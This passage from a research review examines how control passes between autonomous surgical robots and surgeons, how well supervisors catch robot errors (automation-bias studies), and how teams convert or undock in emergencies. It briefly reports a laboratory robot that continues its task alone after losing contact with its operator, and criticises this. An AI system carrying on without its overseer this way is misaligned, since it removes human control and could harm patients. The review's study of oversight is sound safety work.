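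Ferraguti's own method starts with the full offset and gradually shrinks it to zero. Changing the offset stretches the virtual spring, which would move the tool without a command from the surgeon. To prevent this, the software multiplies the force on the tool by a factor that stays at zero until the handle's distance from the matching position and the remaining offset are both below 10 millimetres. The factor reaches 1 when both are below 5 millimetres, a distance at which the spring pulls with only 0.25 newtons. Meanwhile, the surgeon feels the spring's force at the handle, which draws the hand towards alignment.

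Learned controllers also complicate the handover because they often send movements in batches, and some may still be queued when the surgeon takes over. *HELP* (2026) describes a non-surgical system that immediately deletes any queued movements and keeps the robot on standby until the human's control signal is synchronised.

### Limiting the energy released at the switch

The motors can add energy to the system when they shrink the offset. If they add it faster than friction removes it, the handle and tool can start to shake each other. A passive system cannot do this, because it never gives out more energy than it has stored or received.

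Ferraguti keeps the system passive with two "energy tanks", one for the handle and one for the tool. Each tank is a running total in the software. Damping, which slows movement, adds to the total, and any force that drives movement subtracts from it. The software can transfer energy between the tanks, but if one falls below a set minimum, the coupling force on that side drops to zero. The total energy H of both devices and both tanks then satisfies

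dH/dt ≤ F_surgeon · v_handle + F_tissue · v_tool

The right side is the power supplied by the surgeon's hand and the patient's tissue, where each v is a velocity. The total energy can never rise faster than this, so the controller cannot create energy.

Ferraguti tested the method on a model abdomen. The robot inserted a needle by itself, then a person took over to pull it out and reinsert it, as if it had missed the tumour. The handle and needle aligned within about two seconds, without spikes or oscillations. The test did not cover rotation, because the handle had no motors to turn it and the needle kept a fixed angle. The method also assumes that the surgeon is close enough to the robot for any delay to be negligible, so it would need changes for long-distance surgery.

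A passive system can still make dangerous movements. Pushing with 4 newtons at 10 millimetres per second uses only 0.04 joules per second. Each of Ferraguti's tanks could hold 20 joules, and 10 would sustain that push for over four minutes, long enough to drive an instrument through an organ. Preventing this requires separate limits on force and speed. But if a tank empties, the instrument stops responding to the surgeon, possibly during an emergency.

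### Automatic aortic repair in four patients

The first human trial of automatic aortic repair used several of these forms of takeover. The patients had aneurysms in the abdominal part of the aorta, the body's main artery. Surgeons can line an aneurysm with a stent graft, which is a fabric tube on a metal frame. They push it up through the arteries from the groin.

Liang and colleagues operated on two men and two women between February and April 2022. Before each operation, an experienced doctor measured the route on a CT scan, and the team turned the route into a list of steps, each with a distance, speed and angle. The robot advanced the graft at 10 millimetres per second, slowed to 1 millimetre per second near the target, and then released the graft.

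After every step, the robot waited for the surgeon to click a confirm button. It could have continued without pausing, but the team added the pause for ethical and safety reasons. The surgeon could override the robot and later return it to automatic mode. If the force on a device exceeded 2 newtons, the robot halted so that the surgeon could take control. The console also had a physical and an on-screen emergency stop.

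The automatic program did only part of the repair. The surgeon loaded each device, moved it to a starting point, and guided a wire into the opening for the graft's second leg.

All four grafts ended up in the right place. None of the patients had complications during the operation or major cardiac events, and later scans showed no leaks around the grafts. The team followed the patients for six months. The operations took 110 minutes on average, ranging from 75 to 178. Liang and colleagues also report that automation cut the average time from 180 minutes to 128, but they compared operations on silicone models with earlier operations on patients.

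The surgeons never had to intervene during an automatic step, so the trial provides no evidence about how well an override, or a return to automatic mode, works in a living person. Liang and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies of another vascular robot, the CorPath GRX, in which surgeons had to intervene manually in 5.9% to 7.4% of cases, and sometimes in over 15% when they used its automated movements. Even at 15%, four operations in a row would pass without an intervention about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). The team also describes the patients' anatomy as straightforward, although one patient's artery was 29.7 millimetres wide just above the bulge, over the study's 28-millimetre limit.

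### Is there enough time to take over?

A takeover is fast enough only if

t_detect + t_alert + t_orient + t_align < t_margin

Passing control to the surgeon involves detecting the problem, alerting the surgeon, giving the surgeon time to understand the situation, and aligning and engaging the controls. If these steps take longer than the time left before the patient comes to harm, the robot needs a safe way to wait, as Gao and colleagues also conclude for robots in general.

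Pagliara and colleagues measured part of the handover time. In 20 trials, an operator used a hand controller to take over a bolting robot after a simulated tool failure. The time from stopping the robot to gaining effective control was 3 to 10 seconds. This excludes the time needed to notice a fault, and the same experienced operator did every trial.

Even the fastest of these takeovers would use up the kidney robot's whole 3-second margin, so the robot has to stop before handing over control. The time available for the handover then depends on how long the patient can safely wait with the instruments where they stopped. If the kidney can safely stay clamped for another three minutes, a 10-second transfer matters little, and most of the time will go on working out what went wrong.

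Taking over from a surgical robot could be faster than taking over from the bolting robot if the surgeon is already at the console and motors align the handles. Pagliara and colleagues expect automatic alignment to save time on their robot too, but it would require better hardware and add another possible source of failure. In many cases the surgical takeover will probably be slower, because tissue, unlike a bolt, moves and bleeds, and the surgeon has to establish which vessels the robot has already clipped or cut. A surgeon supervising from the bedside may also have to walk to the console.

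Researchers have far more data on takeovers in cars than in surgical robots. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean time was 2.72 seconds, though the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A time limit based on the mean would be too short for the minority of drivers who take much longer. The review recommends predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer. A surgical robot could likewise call the surgeon earlier when the surgeon is away from the console. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes two cars that warned their drivers too late, only about half a second before leaving the lane.

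A fast takeover can be a poor one if the person acts before understanding the situation, according to research cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026). In a driving simulator experiment reported in *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover*, about 18% to 26% of participants took control before looking back at the road. Fewer than 3% did so when an earlier warning had told them to start monitoring. A surgical robot could give a similar warning when its uncertainty begins to rise, though the supervising surgeon might not be paying enough attention to use it.

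### Failed takeovers and unclear authority

One of the 20 bolting takeovers failed because the robot's arm collided with itself. The screen showed the whole arm, but the operator did not notice. A surgeon at a console could make the same mistake by concentrating on the instrument tips while the arms collide above the patient. The bedside assistant should therefore watch the arms during a takeover, and the robot should keep its collision limits on. If the surgeon still cannot gain control, the team may have to stop using the robot.

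Splitting the work between two people can also cause errors. In tests of an eye-surgery robot on artificial eyes, an assistant changed the software settings while the surgeon operated. *Microinterventional system for robot-assisted gonioscopic surgery* reports that some trials took longer because the assistant made mistakes when switching the software on and off. The surgeon should be able to change modes without relying on someone else.

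Unclear authority during a handover is dangerous because each person may expect the other to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends making every transfer explicit and recording who had control, when it changed and whether the recipient accepted it. The handover message should cover the robot's state, the hazard, the available actions and the time remaining. In gallbladder surgery, it might read: "Right arm stopped, clip half closed on artery. Left arm holding gallbladder. Camera working. Keep right jaws closed."

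The problem is most serious when a robot has two consoles, as in the Chinese telesurgery trial. Suppose both surgeons take control at once and the software averages their commands. If one steers to the left of a vessel and the other to the right, the instrument may go straight into it. *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* mentions a training system that lets two users share control, with an adjustable weight for each. Sharing control makes sense for teaching, but in an emergency one person should have sole control of each instrument, and both consoles should show who that is.

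### Handing control back to the robot

The robot's old plan may no longer fit once the surgeon has changed the scene, as can also happen after an emergency stop. Suppose an automatic program still had to advance a graft by 40 millimetres, and the surgeon has since pushed it 15 of those millimetres by hand. Resuming the old step would overshoot the target by 15 millimetres. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend using fresh observations to check both the robot and its surroundings, discarding outdated actions, and confirming that the robot can still complete the task. A person should also authorise any restart after a failure. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement under human control of the team.

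The rules for taking control and returning it should differ. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the human can take control without the robot's agreement, but the robot regains it only if both agree. In surgery, the surgeon would offer to return control, and the software would accept only if its map matched a new image of the tissue. If the software could not recognise the surgeon's stitches, the surgeon would have to continue by hand.

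Control could also pass back and forth repeatedly if the same risk threshold governed both directions. Gao and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which avoids this by using a separate threshold for returning control to the robot. For example, a robot might call the surgeon when its estimated risk of failure exceeds 10%, and take control back only when the risk falls below 2%. ThriftyDAgger also waits until the robot's proposed action agrees with the human's before the robot takes over again. Ten people played a memory game while using it to supervise simulated robots inserting pegs, and both the people and the robots did better than with the next-best methods. But its risk estimate measures the chance of failing the task, not the chance of injuring a patient.

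The surgeon may want to hand only one arm back to automatic control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a two-armed teleoperation system blocks manual commands to the selected arm and verifies the switch before that arm starts its planned movement. This order prevents the person and the software from commanding the same arm at once. The other arm stays under manual control.

A surgical robot should never treat the surgeon's silence as permission to resume. If the connection is lost, the robot should use its waiting fallback. *Prompt2Auto* (2025) describes a laboratory robot that instead continues a task on its own when it loses contact with its operator. If a surgeon had taken over because the robot had chosen the wrong vessel, resuming like this could repeat the error with nobody in control.

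## Can a supervising surgeon catch an error in time?

A supervising surgeon can catch some errors but is not a reliable safeguard. In the experiment closest to real surgery, surgeons looking at still images accepted three out of five wrong suggestions about where to cut. Almost nothing is known about how well they would catch a moving robot's errors. In their 2026 review, Cho and colleagues point out that researchers have put far more effort into making robots autonomous than into helping surgeons oversee them, even though surgeons remain responsible for the result.

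### Four steps between an error and a stop

To stop an error, the surgeon has to notice a change, understand that it is wrong, decide to step in, and act.

Surgeons miss errors they can't see, as when the simpler kidney robot cut into tumours hidden behind other tissue. They also miss errors when their attention drifts. A robot that works well for hours gives the surgeon almost nothing to do, and people are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. *The digital scalpel* describes the same problem in aviation, nuclear power and process control, where operators who trust a system enough become worse at detecting its errors.

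To understand a movement, the surgeon has to know what the robot is supposed to be doing. When the gallbladder robot SRT-H moves its clip applier towards the bile duct, the movement could be the correct next step, a small overshoot that the software will fix, or the start of a serious injury. A robot that corrects itself several times per operation may make these harder to distinguish, because the surgeon gets used to odd movements that turn out to be harmless.

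At the third step, the main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Plausible errors are the hardest to reject. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which surgeons rated AI answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases, then saw experts' answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from approval to disapproval and only 2.59% the other way. A surgeon may also hesitate because an unnecessary stop wastes time, especially while a kidney is clamped.

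Acting is the step engineers have measured best and is probably the least likely to fail. If a surgeon succeeds at each of the four steps 90% of the time, the chance of succeeding at all four is about 66% (0.9⁴). A perfect stop button would raise that to 73%. The surgeon also has to complete all four steps in the time available, which is about 3 seconds if the kidney robot turns straight towards the tumour with a full margin to cross.

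### The experiment with 19 surgeons

Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested how well surgeons judge an AI's suggestions, in a study published in *Surgical Endoscopy*. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), an item in a newsletter for surgeons, summarises it. In a controlled two-phase experiment, 19 surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. The frames had mock overlays suggesting where to cut, rather than the output of a real AI system.

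| Suggestion | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (71) | 43 (60.6%) | 28 (39.4%) |
| Correct (about 160) | about 123 (76.9%) | about 37 (23.1%) |

The counts in the bottom row are estimates calculated from the surgeons' overall accuracy of 65.4%. If they are right, a surgeon who accepted every suggestion without looking would have scored about 69%, slightly better than the real surgeons did. That comparison is a little unfair to them, because accepting a bad line could injure the bile duct, which is much worse than the time lost by rejecting a good one. The surgeons rejected 28 bad lines and about 37 good ones, but they accepted most of the bad lines.

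With only 71 incorrect suggestions, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 49% to 71%. The uncertainty is wider than this range because each surgeon judged several frames.

The acceptance rate also does not show how much of the problem was automation bias, since some surgeons might have chosen the same bad line without any overlay. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI ran in the background and physicians never saw its suggestion, they still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The patient suffers either way, but the remedies differ. A surgeon swayed by an overlay may need a different display, while one who cannot tell a good line from a bad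 one needs training or a clearer view.

The most important limit is that the surgeons in the experiment judged a still suggestion rather than stopping a moving robot. They were asked whether a line was right, so they did not have to notice that something was happening or press a button in time to stop a blade. The 60.6% therefore leaves out two of the four ways to fail. However, a surgeon in a real operation sees depth and movement, has watched the anatomy emerge during the dissection, and knows that a patient could be harmed. These cues probably help most with slow, visible errors, and a live supervisor could well do worse than the surgeons in the experiment when errors are fast.

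### How strong is automation bias?

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the largest effect, which comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

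A system that gets worse gradually may be even harder to catch. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% said unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% agreed when asked directly. The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Still, a surgical robot could deteriorate similarly, for example as a tracking marker slowly works loose.

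Other studies found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists dropped their own judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in only about 7% of cases. They tended to keep their first assessment whether the AI was right or wrong. Time pressure did not make the bias more common, but it may have made it more severe. Doctors can also trust an AI too little. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. A supervising surgeon who distrusted a robot in this way would keep interrupting it when it was working properly.

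An AI display can also make surgeons safer. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026) asked 20 surgeons to draw the best line for a cut near the pancreas, first on an ordinary image and then on one where software had highlighted the pancreas and nearby vessels. Three experts rated the lines without knowing which image each came from. The odds of an unsafe line were 75% lower with the highlights. Part of that gain may have come from practice, because the surgeons always saw the plain version of each case first. In a second test that varied the order, surgeons found the main artery to the liver 9.5 seconds sooner with the highlights.

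Ishibayashi and colleagues' software showed surgeons where the organs were, and the surgeons chose where to cut. The overlays in the 19-surgeon experiment suggested where to cut. This difference may explain why the first display helped surgeons and the second misled them, though the second was also deliberately wrong. If so, a supervisor's screen should show which structure the robot has identified as the artery, as well as where it plans to cut.

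### Watching a robot that moves

No published experiment appears to have injected errors into a moving surgical robot and timed how quickly surgeons react. The studies of automated assistants listed in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* mostly measured the surgeon's workload, speed or confidence. For example, *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a robot that sucks away blood while a person steers the other instruments. The robot used brain signals and eye tracking to estimate when that person was busy, with 80% accuracy, and started suctioning at those moments. People finished the task faster and found it less mentally demanding. A lower workload might free a surgeon to watch for errors or might leave the surgeon bored, and these measurements cannot distinguish the two.

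The closest indirect evidence comes from the test of the simpler kidney robot, in which the supervisor prevented one collision but missed three cuts into tumours. Four trials on gel kidneys cannot give a reliable detection rate.

Surgeons already supervise trainees and take back the instruments when necessary, which is a reason to expect them to do better with a robot than the still-image experiments suggest. But a trainee who is unsure usually slows down or asks a question, and makes mistakes that the surgeon once made. A learned controller may move towards the wrong duct as smoothly as towards the right one.

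There is far more data on how drivers and pilots supervise automation, but their response times transfer poorly to surgery. A surgeon may need longer than the 2.72 seconds that drivers take on average to take over a car, a time that would just fit within the kidney robot's margin. Researchers usually time drivers from the car's alarm, whereas a surgeon may have to notice the error unaided. Drivers also take over a familiar task, with the hazard in plain view. Pilots at cruising altitude often have minutes to work out a problem, and a second pilot to help. The pattern of errors probably carries over better than the times. A supervising surgeon could make both of the mistakes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in aviation and similar work: overlooking problems that an automated system fails to flag, and acting on its wrong advice.

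### Would a preview of the next movement help?

A robot can show its next movement on the screen before it starts, so the supervisor can check it without time pressure. This worked well on the kidney robot, although the faulty plans that its supervisor rejected were clearly wrong. With a preview, the supervisor has to judge a still suggestion, which the 19 surgeons did badly. Supervisors will probably catch a plan in the wrong part of the picture more often than one that is 3 millimetres off.

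Bone surgery provides some evidence about such small errors. *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality* (Cho, Do and colleagues, 2025) examines the check before a robot drills, when someone must confirm that the software has correctly matched an X-ray to the patient's CT scan. Five engineers, acting as technical staff, judged whether matches on pelvis images were accurate to within 2 millimetres. Each did this without help, with an AI checker, and with an AI checker that explained its verdicts. The explanations included a heat map of the areas that most influenced the AI.

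| Who judged the match | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 54.7% |
| Person with AI | 71% |
| Person with AI and explanations | 68.1% |
| AI alone | 76% |

The AI did worse with a person supervising it than it did alone, because the participants often failed to override it when it was wrong and sometimes overrode it when it was right. The explanations increased their trust without improving their accuracy. The study had only five participants and 12 images per condition, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study, and surgeons might do better than engineers. The AI alone was not safe either, since it accepted a bad match in about 19% of all cases, and nearly half of the matches it accepted were bad.

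### Slower movement, training and a second observer

Slowing the robot near vessels gives the surgeon more time for all four steps. Suppose a surgeon needs 4 seconds from the start of an error to press the button. In that time, a tool travels 20 millimetres at 5 millimetres per second, but only 4 millimetres at 1 millimetre per second. Using the lower speed for only the last 10 millimetres adds 8 seconds to each approach, or nearly 7 minutes over 50 approaches. That delay is acceptable when removing a gallbladder, but often not when an organ is clamped. Slowing the robot does not help a surgeon who cannot see that the target is wrong, and it may make supervision duller. No published study appears to have tested whether surgeons catch more errors at lower speeds.

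Surgeons' training needs to include robot failures. If a robot makes a dangerous error in one operation in 500, a surgeon who supervises 100 operations a year will meet one about every five years. Simulated operations with planned failures could provide that experience in an afternoon. Lessons about AI are probably not enough. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes a study in which 44 physicians took 20 hours of training on how AI models work and how to spot their errors. They still followed wrong suggestions when the AI's advice sounded confident. Practising on a robot that fails without warning may work better, but there seems to be no direct test of this with surgeons supervising autonomous robots.

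A hospital could continue this practice during real operations by occasionally showing a deliberately wrong plan while the robot's arms are locked. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. The software would have to block the fake plan even if the surgeon approved it. A bug in that block would create a new risk of injury, so for now the simulator is the better place for this practice.

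It would make more sense to give a second observer a different job from the first, such as tracing the duct on a separate image without seeing the robot's plan. If two surgeons each catch 39.4% of bad suggestions, as in the 19-surgeon experiment, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch about 63%. But two people looking at the same misleading picture will often make the same mistake, and each may relax because the other is watching.

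### When confirmations become routine

Requiring the surgeon's approval before an irreversible action is the most popular safeguard in proposed designs. *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay, 2026) describes a tiny robot that would travel through the womb by itself but wait for a physician's approval before cutting tissue or placing an implant. The physician could also pause, redirect or retrieve it at any time. Ten experts, including gynaecologists, nurses and engineers, stressed the need for this kind of supervision. The robot is only a concept, so the experts' opinions are not evidence that the approvals would catch errors.

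The case against frequent confirmations is that people stop reading them. If a robot asks for approval 40 times per operation and one request in 2,000 is wrong, the surgeon would see a wrong request about once every 50 operations. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that repeated acceptance can turn a surgeon's active reasoning into passive confirmation. The record of those clicks may even do harm by making it look as though somebody checked every step.

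The effort needed to reject a robot's plan also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. On a surgical robot, approving a plan might take one click, while rejecting it might mean another scan and a new plan. Designers should make the first step of rejecting a plan as easy as approving it, and keep the robot still while the team decides what to do next.

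A pause for confirmation has value even if the surgeon clicks without thinking, because the instrument is at rest and the rest of the team has a moment to object. This is a reason for a few well-placed pauses rather than many. In gallbladder removal, the obvious places are before the first clip on each structure and before each cut.

For those few confirmations, the surgeon could also mark the artery on the screen before seeing the robot's choice, rather than just click, and the robot would proceed only if the two marks agreed. The heart-sound trial gives some reason to doubt that this would help. Neely reports that physicians who had to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer did worse in the final block than those who saw the AI first (52% against 65%). But those physicians could still change their minds to match the AI, whereas a mismatch between the marks would stop the robot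 even if the surgeon was inclined to defer to it. The check would not help if surgeon and robot both mistook the same duct for the artery.

### Losing the skill to take over

A surgeon who rarely operates by hand may notice an error in time but be unable to finish the step. Automation also makes this worse because the robot would do the routine cases and leave the surgeon with the difficult ones, where the tissue is inflamed or already bleeding.

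Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors who had used AI became worse at finding precancerous growths without it. Spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from sewing an artery, so the effect may differ in size for surgeons. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* stresses that using AI does not always erode skill, and proposes testing whether trainees still perform well when the guidance is switched off. Hospitals could test qualified surgeons in the same way, by having them regularly do the automated steps by hand and comparing the results over time. Surgeons who had learned the operation before the robot arrived would start with an advantage over their successors.

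### What patients expect from the surgeon

Patients also worry about this. Wu and colleagues interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. One asked, if a surgeon has relied on the robot until it fails, "does the surgeon actually know how to finish the surgery?" Another feared that the surgeon would have too little time to correct a glitch.

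All the patients expected the surgeon to be physically present while the robot did the work, to stay actively involved, and to intervene if necessary. Fifty-six percent were highly willing to have an operation with a semi-autonomous robot. This fell to 43% if the robot controlled the instruments (46% in the paper's abstract) and 14% if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. Before agreeing, 98% would want to know how the surgeon would use the robot, and 74% how the surgeon would deal with a system failure.

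These answers come from a small group at one hospital, and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted took part. Most of the patients had never encountered the kind of robot they were asked to imagine, and the introduction they heard beforehand included the benefits. They clearly wanted a surgeon in the room, but a surgeon's presence alone does not provide the protection they expect. Clinicians who promise during consent that "your surgeon will be watching throughout" should also explain which errors the surgeon could realistically stop and which the robot's own limits and monitors would have to prevent.

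## What does the team do when the robot cannot continue?

The team first tries to clear the fault. If that fails, they free the instruments from the tissue, remove them, move the arms away and finish the operation by hand. A malfunction forces da Vinci teams to do this about once every 1,000 to 2,000 operations. They stop using the robot far more often because of the patient's condition, for example when a tumour has spread or an artery tears.

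### Faults that a restart can clear

*Expert consensus on robotic surgery for colorectal cancer (2015 edition)* (Xu and Qin, 2016) describes two classes of fault in teleoperated robots, recoverable and non-recoverable. After a recoverable fault, a light on the arm turns yellow and an alarm sounds. Staff follow the on-screen instructions, and the surgeon carries on. After a non-recoverable fault, the light turns red. Staff note the error number for the manufacturer and restart the robot, which sometimes clears the fault. If repeated restarts fail, they remove the robot and convert to keyhole or open surgery.

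A surgical robot can stop for a trivial reason. *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery* describes two sudden stops during chest operations. One happened because the power cable came unplugged. In the other, the robot stopped itself after detecting an abnormal current while the bedside doctor was using an electric scalpel.

A team can endanger the patient by troubleshooting for too long. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman et al., 2016) describes a heart or chest operation in which an electronic part failed and caused a non-recoverable error. The surgeon chose to work the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide holding the working space open escaped, and the patient was injured. A team can guard against this by agreeing, before the first restart, how many minutes the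 patient can wait.

A checklist may also save time. In *Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025) randomised 31 surgeons and trainees to handle simulated da Vinci faults with or without a checklist. The checklist group resolved the third fault 43% faster.

The term "non-recoverable" can cause confusion. *When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cardiac arrest and major vascular injuries as well as for robot failures. Restarting the robot would waste time in a cardiac arrest, so the whole team needs to use the term in the same way.

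### Freeing the instruments and undocking

A failed robot may leave its jaws closed on tissue, and pulling the instrument out would tear the tissue. For the da Vinci X and Xi, Intuitive tells staff to press Emergency Stop, insert a small wrench into a hole at the top of the instrument, and rotate it about a quarter turn. This opens the jaws. Staff then free the tissue, remove the wrench, and take out the instrument, which they must not reuse. If the jaws are holding a bleeding vessel shut, the team needs another way to control the bleeding before anyone turns the wrench.

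The wrench and the instruments for open surgery have to be within reach. AORN's *When the Robot Malfunctions*, advice from an American nurses' association, recommends opening and counting the basic open-surgery trays before every robotic operation.

Undocking then follows a fixed order on most robots. Staff straighten the instruments' wrists, remove the instruments, detach the arms from the ports, and drive the cart away. *Standardising robotic system setup*, a consensus of robotic surgery experts, warns that the patient cart will not drive while even one arm is attached to a trocar. A team that pulls the arm, instrument and trocar out of the patient together to save time may therefore find that the cart will not move, because the trocar is still attached to the arm. If the power has failed, staff can use a manual drive lever to move the cart.

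Some newer robots, such as Medtronic's Hugo, have a separate cart for each arm, so staff can wheel three arms away and leave the fourth pressing on a vessel.

### A major bleed, minute by minute

For *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) asked 52 people from ten countries, mostly surgeons and first assistants, what a team should do. The panel voted anonymously over several rounds, and 37 statements reached the 80% agreement needed to pass. The panel distinguished controlled undocking, where the team has time to follow a sequence, from uncontrolled undocking, where the patient will die unless someone gets access at once.

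The table below follows a controlled case, in which the surgeon can hold the bleeding vessel with one robotic instrument. The actions come mainly from the statements of Ryan and colleagues' panel. The order is a reconstruction, since the panel voted on individual actions, not their sequence. The times are approximate and come from six drills in which a surgeon cut the pulmonary artery of a pig heart-and-lung model, described in *Emergent robotic surgery conversions* (Bludevich, Fernando and colleagues, 2024).

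| Time after the decision to convert | Surgeon | Bedside assistant and scrub nurse | Circulating nurse | Anaesthetist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 seconds | Declares the emergency and names the arm that must stay | Repeat the arm's name aloud and confirm that the open-surgery set is ready | Turns on the lights and calls for help | Tells the team how stable the patient is |
| 30 seconds to 2 minutes | Stops operating, leaves the console and scrubs | Take out the free instruments, but leave the camera and the holding arm | Gets a gown and gloves ready | Replaces lost blood and prepares for a cardiac arrest |
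| 2 to 3 minutes | Reaches the table and opens the chest or abdomen | Help with the incision, or press on the vessel with a hand-held instrument through a free port | Clears a path for the cart | Leads any resuscitation |
| 3 to 5 minutes | Takes over the pressure by hand or with a clamp | Remove the holding instrument and detach the last arm | Drives the cart away, watching for obstacles | Tells the surgeon whether the patient is recovering |

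In the drills, surgeons took 90 to 193 seconds (132 on average) to reach the bedside after deciding to convert. During that time, nobody is at the console, and a robot arm has to keep steady pressure on the vessel. The panel agreed unanimously that this arm should stay in place until someone has controlled the bleeding another way. A robot that has lost power may not be able to keep up the pressure, so bleeding that the surgeon had under control can become uncontrolled if a serious fault occurs at the same time.

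*Development of a platform-specific objective assessment tool* includes a hospital's quick-reference protocol, which recommends holding the vessel with one of the robot's outer arms, ideally on the same side as the cart, so that the surgeons have room to work on the other side.

If the surgeon cannot hold the vessel, the assistant immediately removes all the instruments, but only on the surgeon's explicit instruction. A trained assistant may open the abdomen and pack it with swabs before the surgeon arrives, and the surgeon may use a quick antiseptic instead of a full scrub.

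Nobody has yet tested the full protocol, and the panel's agreement is not evidence that these steps work. A third of the panel had never experienced an emergency undocking. The panel included only two anaesthetists and nobody who worked mainly as a scrub or circulating nurse, although several statements assign tasks to people in those roles.

### When the heart stops

In a cardiac arrest, the anaesthetist takes charge, and the team's main aim is to start chest compressions. Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, rehearsed this with six teams in Dresden, three on a da Vinci Xi and three on a Hugo. They connected the robot to a mannequin that lay steeply head down under surgical drapes, with the room lights off. After four or five uneventful minutes, the monitor showed ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart quivers without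 pumping.

Each team had to announce the emergency, turn on the lights, call for help, undock the robot and level the table. On the da Vinci, the bedside assistant removed the camera arm and the right arm while nurses removed the two left arms. In their third drill, the teams began undocking after an average of 7 seconds, started chest compressions after 32, and gave an electric shock after 73.

Hübler and colleagues cite data from cardiac arrests in general, in which 17.1% of patients survived if compressions began within two minutes, compared with 14.7% if they began later. Compressions began within two minutes in every drill, though the slowest took 106 seconds. They would probably take longer to begin on a real patient. In an earlier study, the same staff took 4.0 minutes to undock a da Vinci from real patients in routine surgery and 5.6 minutes to undock a Hugo, compared with 21 and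 41 seconds in the drills. Urgency explains some of the difference, but staff also didn't have to avoid injuring organs when they undocked from a mannequin.

In five of the nine Hugo drills, someone started compressions after the instruments were out but while one or two arms were still attached. This would have given the patient 9 to 34 more seconds of compressions. Hübler and colleagues still prefer to wait until the robot is completely clear, because staff can see at a glance whether an arm is attached but not whether an instrument is still inside the patient. That seems the safer rule for a team that rarely practises.

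### How often does the robot force a conversion?

| Evidence on the da Vinci | Malfunctions, as a share of operations | Conversions because of malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Older hospital series, averaged by Alemzadeh and colleagues | 3% | 0.9% |
| Pooled studies up to November 2024 | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| Manufacturer's records for 2022 (X and Xi models) | 2.45% (operations with at least one alert) | 0.05% |

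The pooled figures come from *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025), which combined 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations and put injuries caused by malfunctions at about one in 10,000. The 2022 figures cover all 1.84 million operations performed worldwide with the two models, according to *AUA 2025*, a conference report (Pham, 2025). Teams abandoned another 0.07% of those operations. These records come from Intuitive's own database and may miss problems that never generated an alert or a call to the company.

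Conversions for clinical reasons are much more common than those due to malfunction. *Conversion Rate for Robotic-Assisted Gynecologic Cancer Surgery* (Scalia, Levin and colleagues, 2025) found that surgeons switched to open surgery in 55 of 2,328 operations (2.4%). Some did so only to remove a large specimen, and in ovarian cancer the usual reason was that the disease had grown into surrounding structures. For robotic removal of a lobe of the lung, Bludevich and colleagues cite a conversion rate of 6%, and 17.9% of those conversions were emergencies. That is about one emergency conversion in every 93 operations, roughly ten times the pooled rate of conversions due to malfunction.

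### Why adverse event reports cannot give a rate

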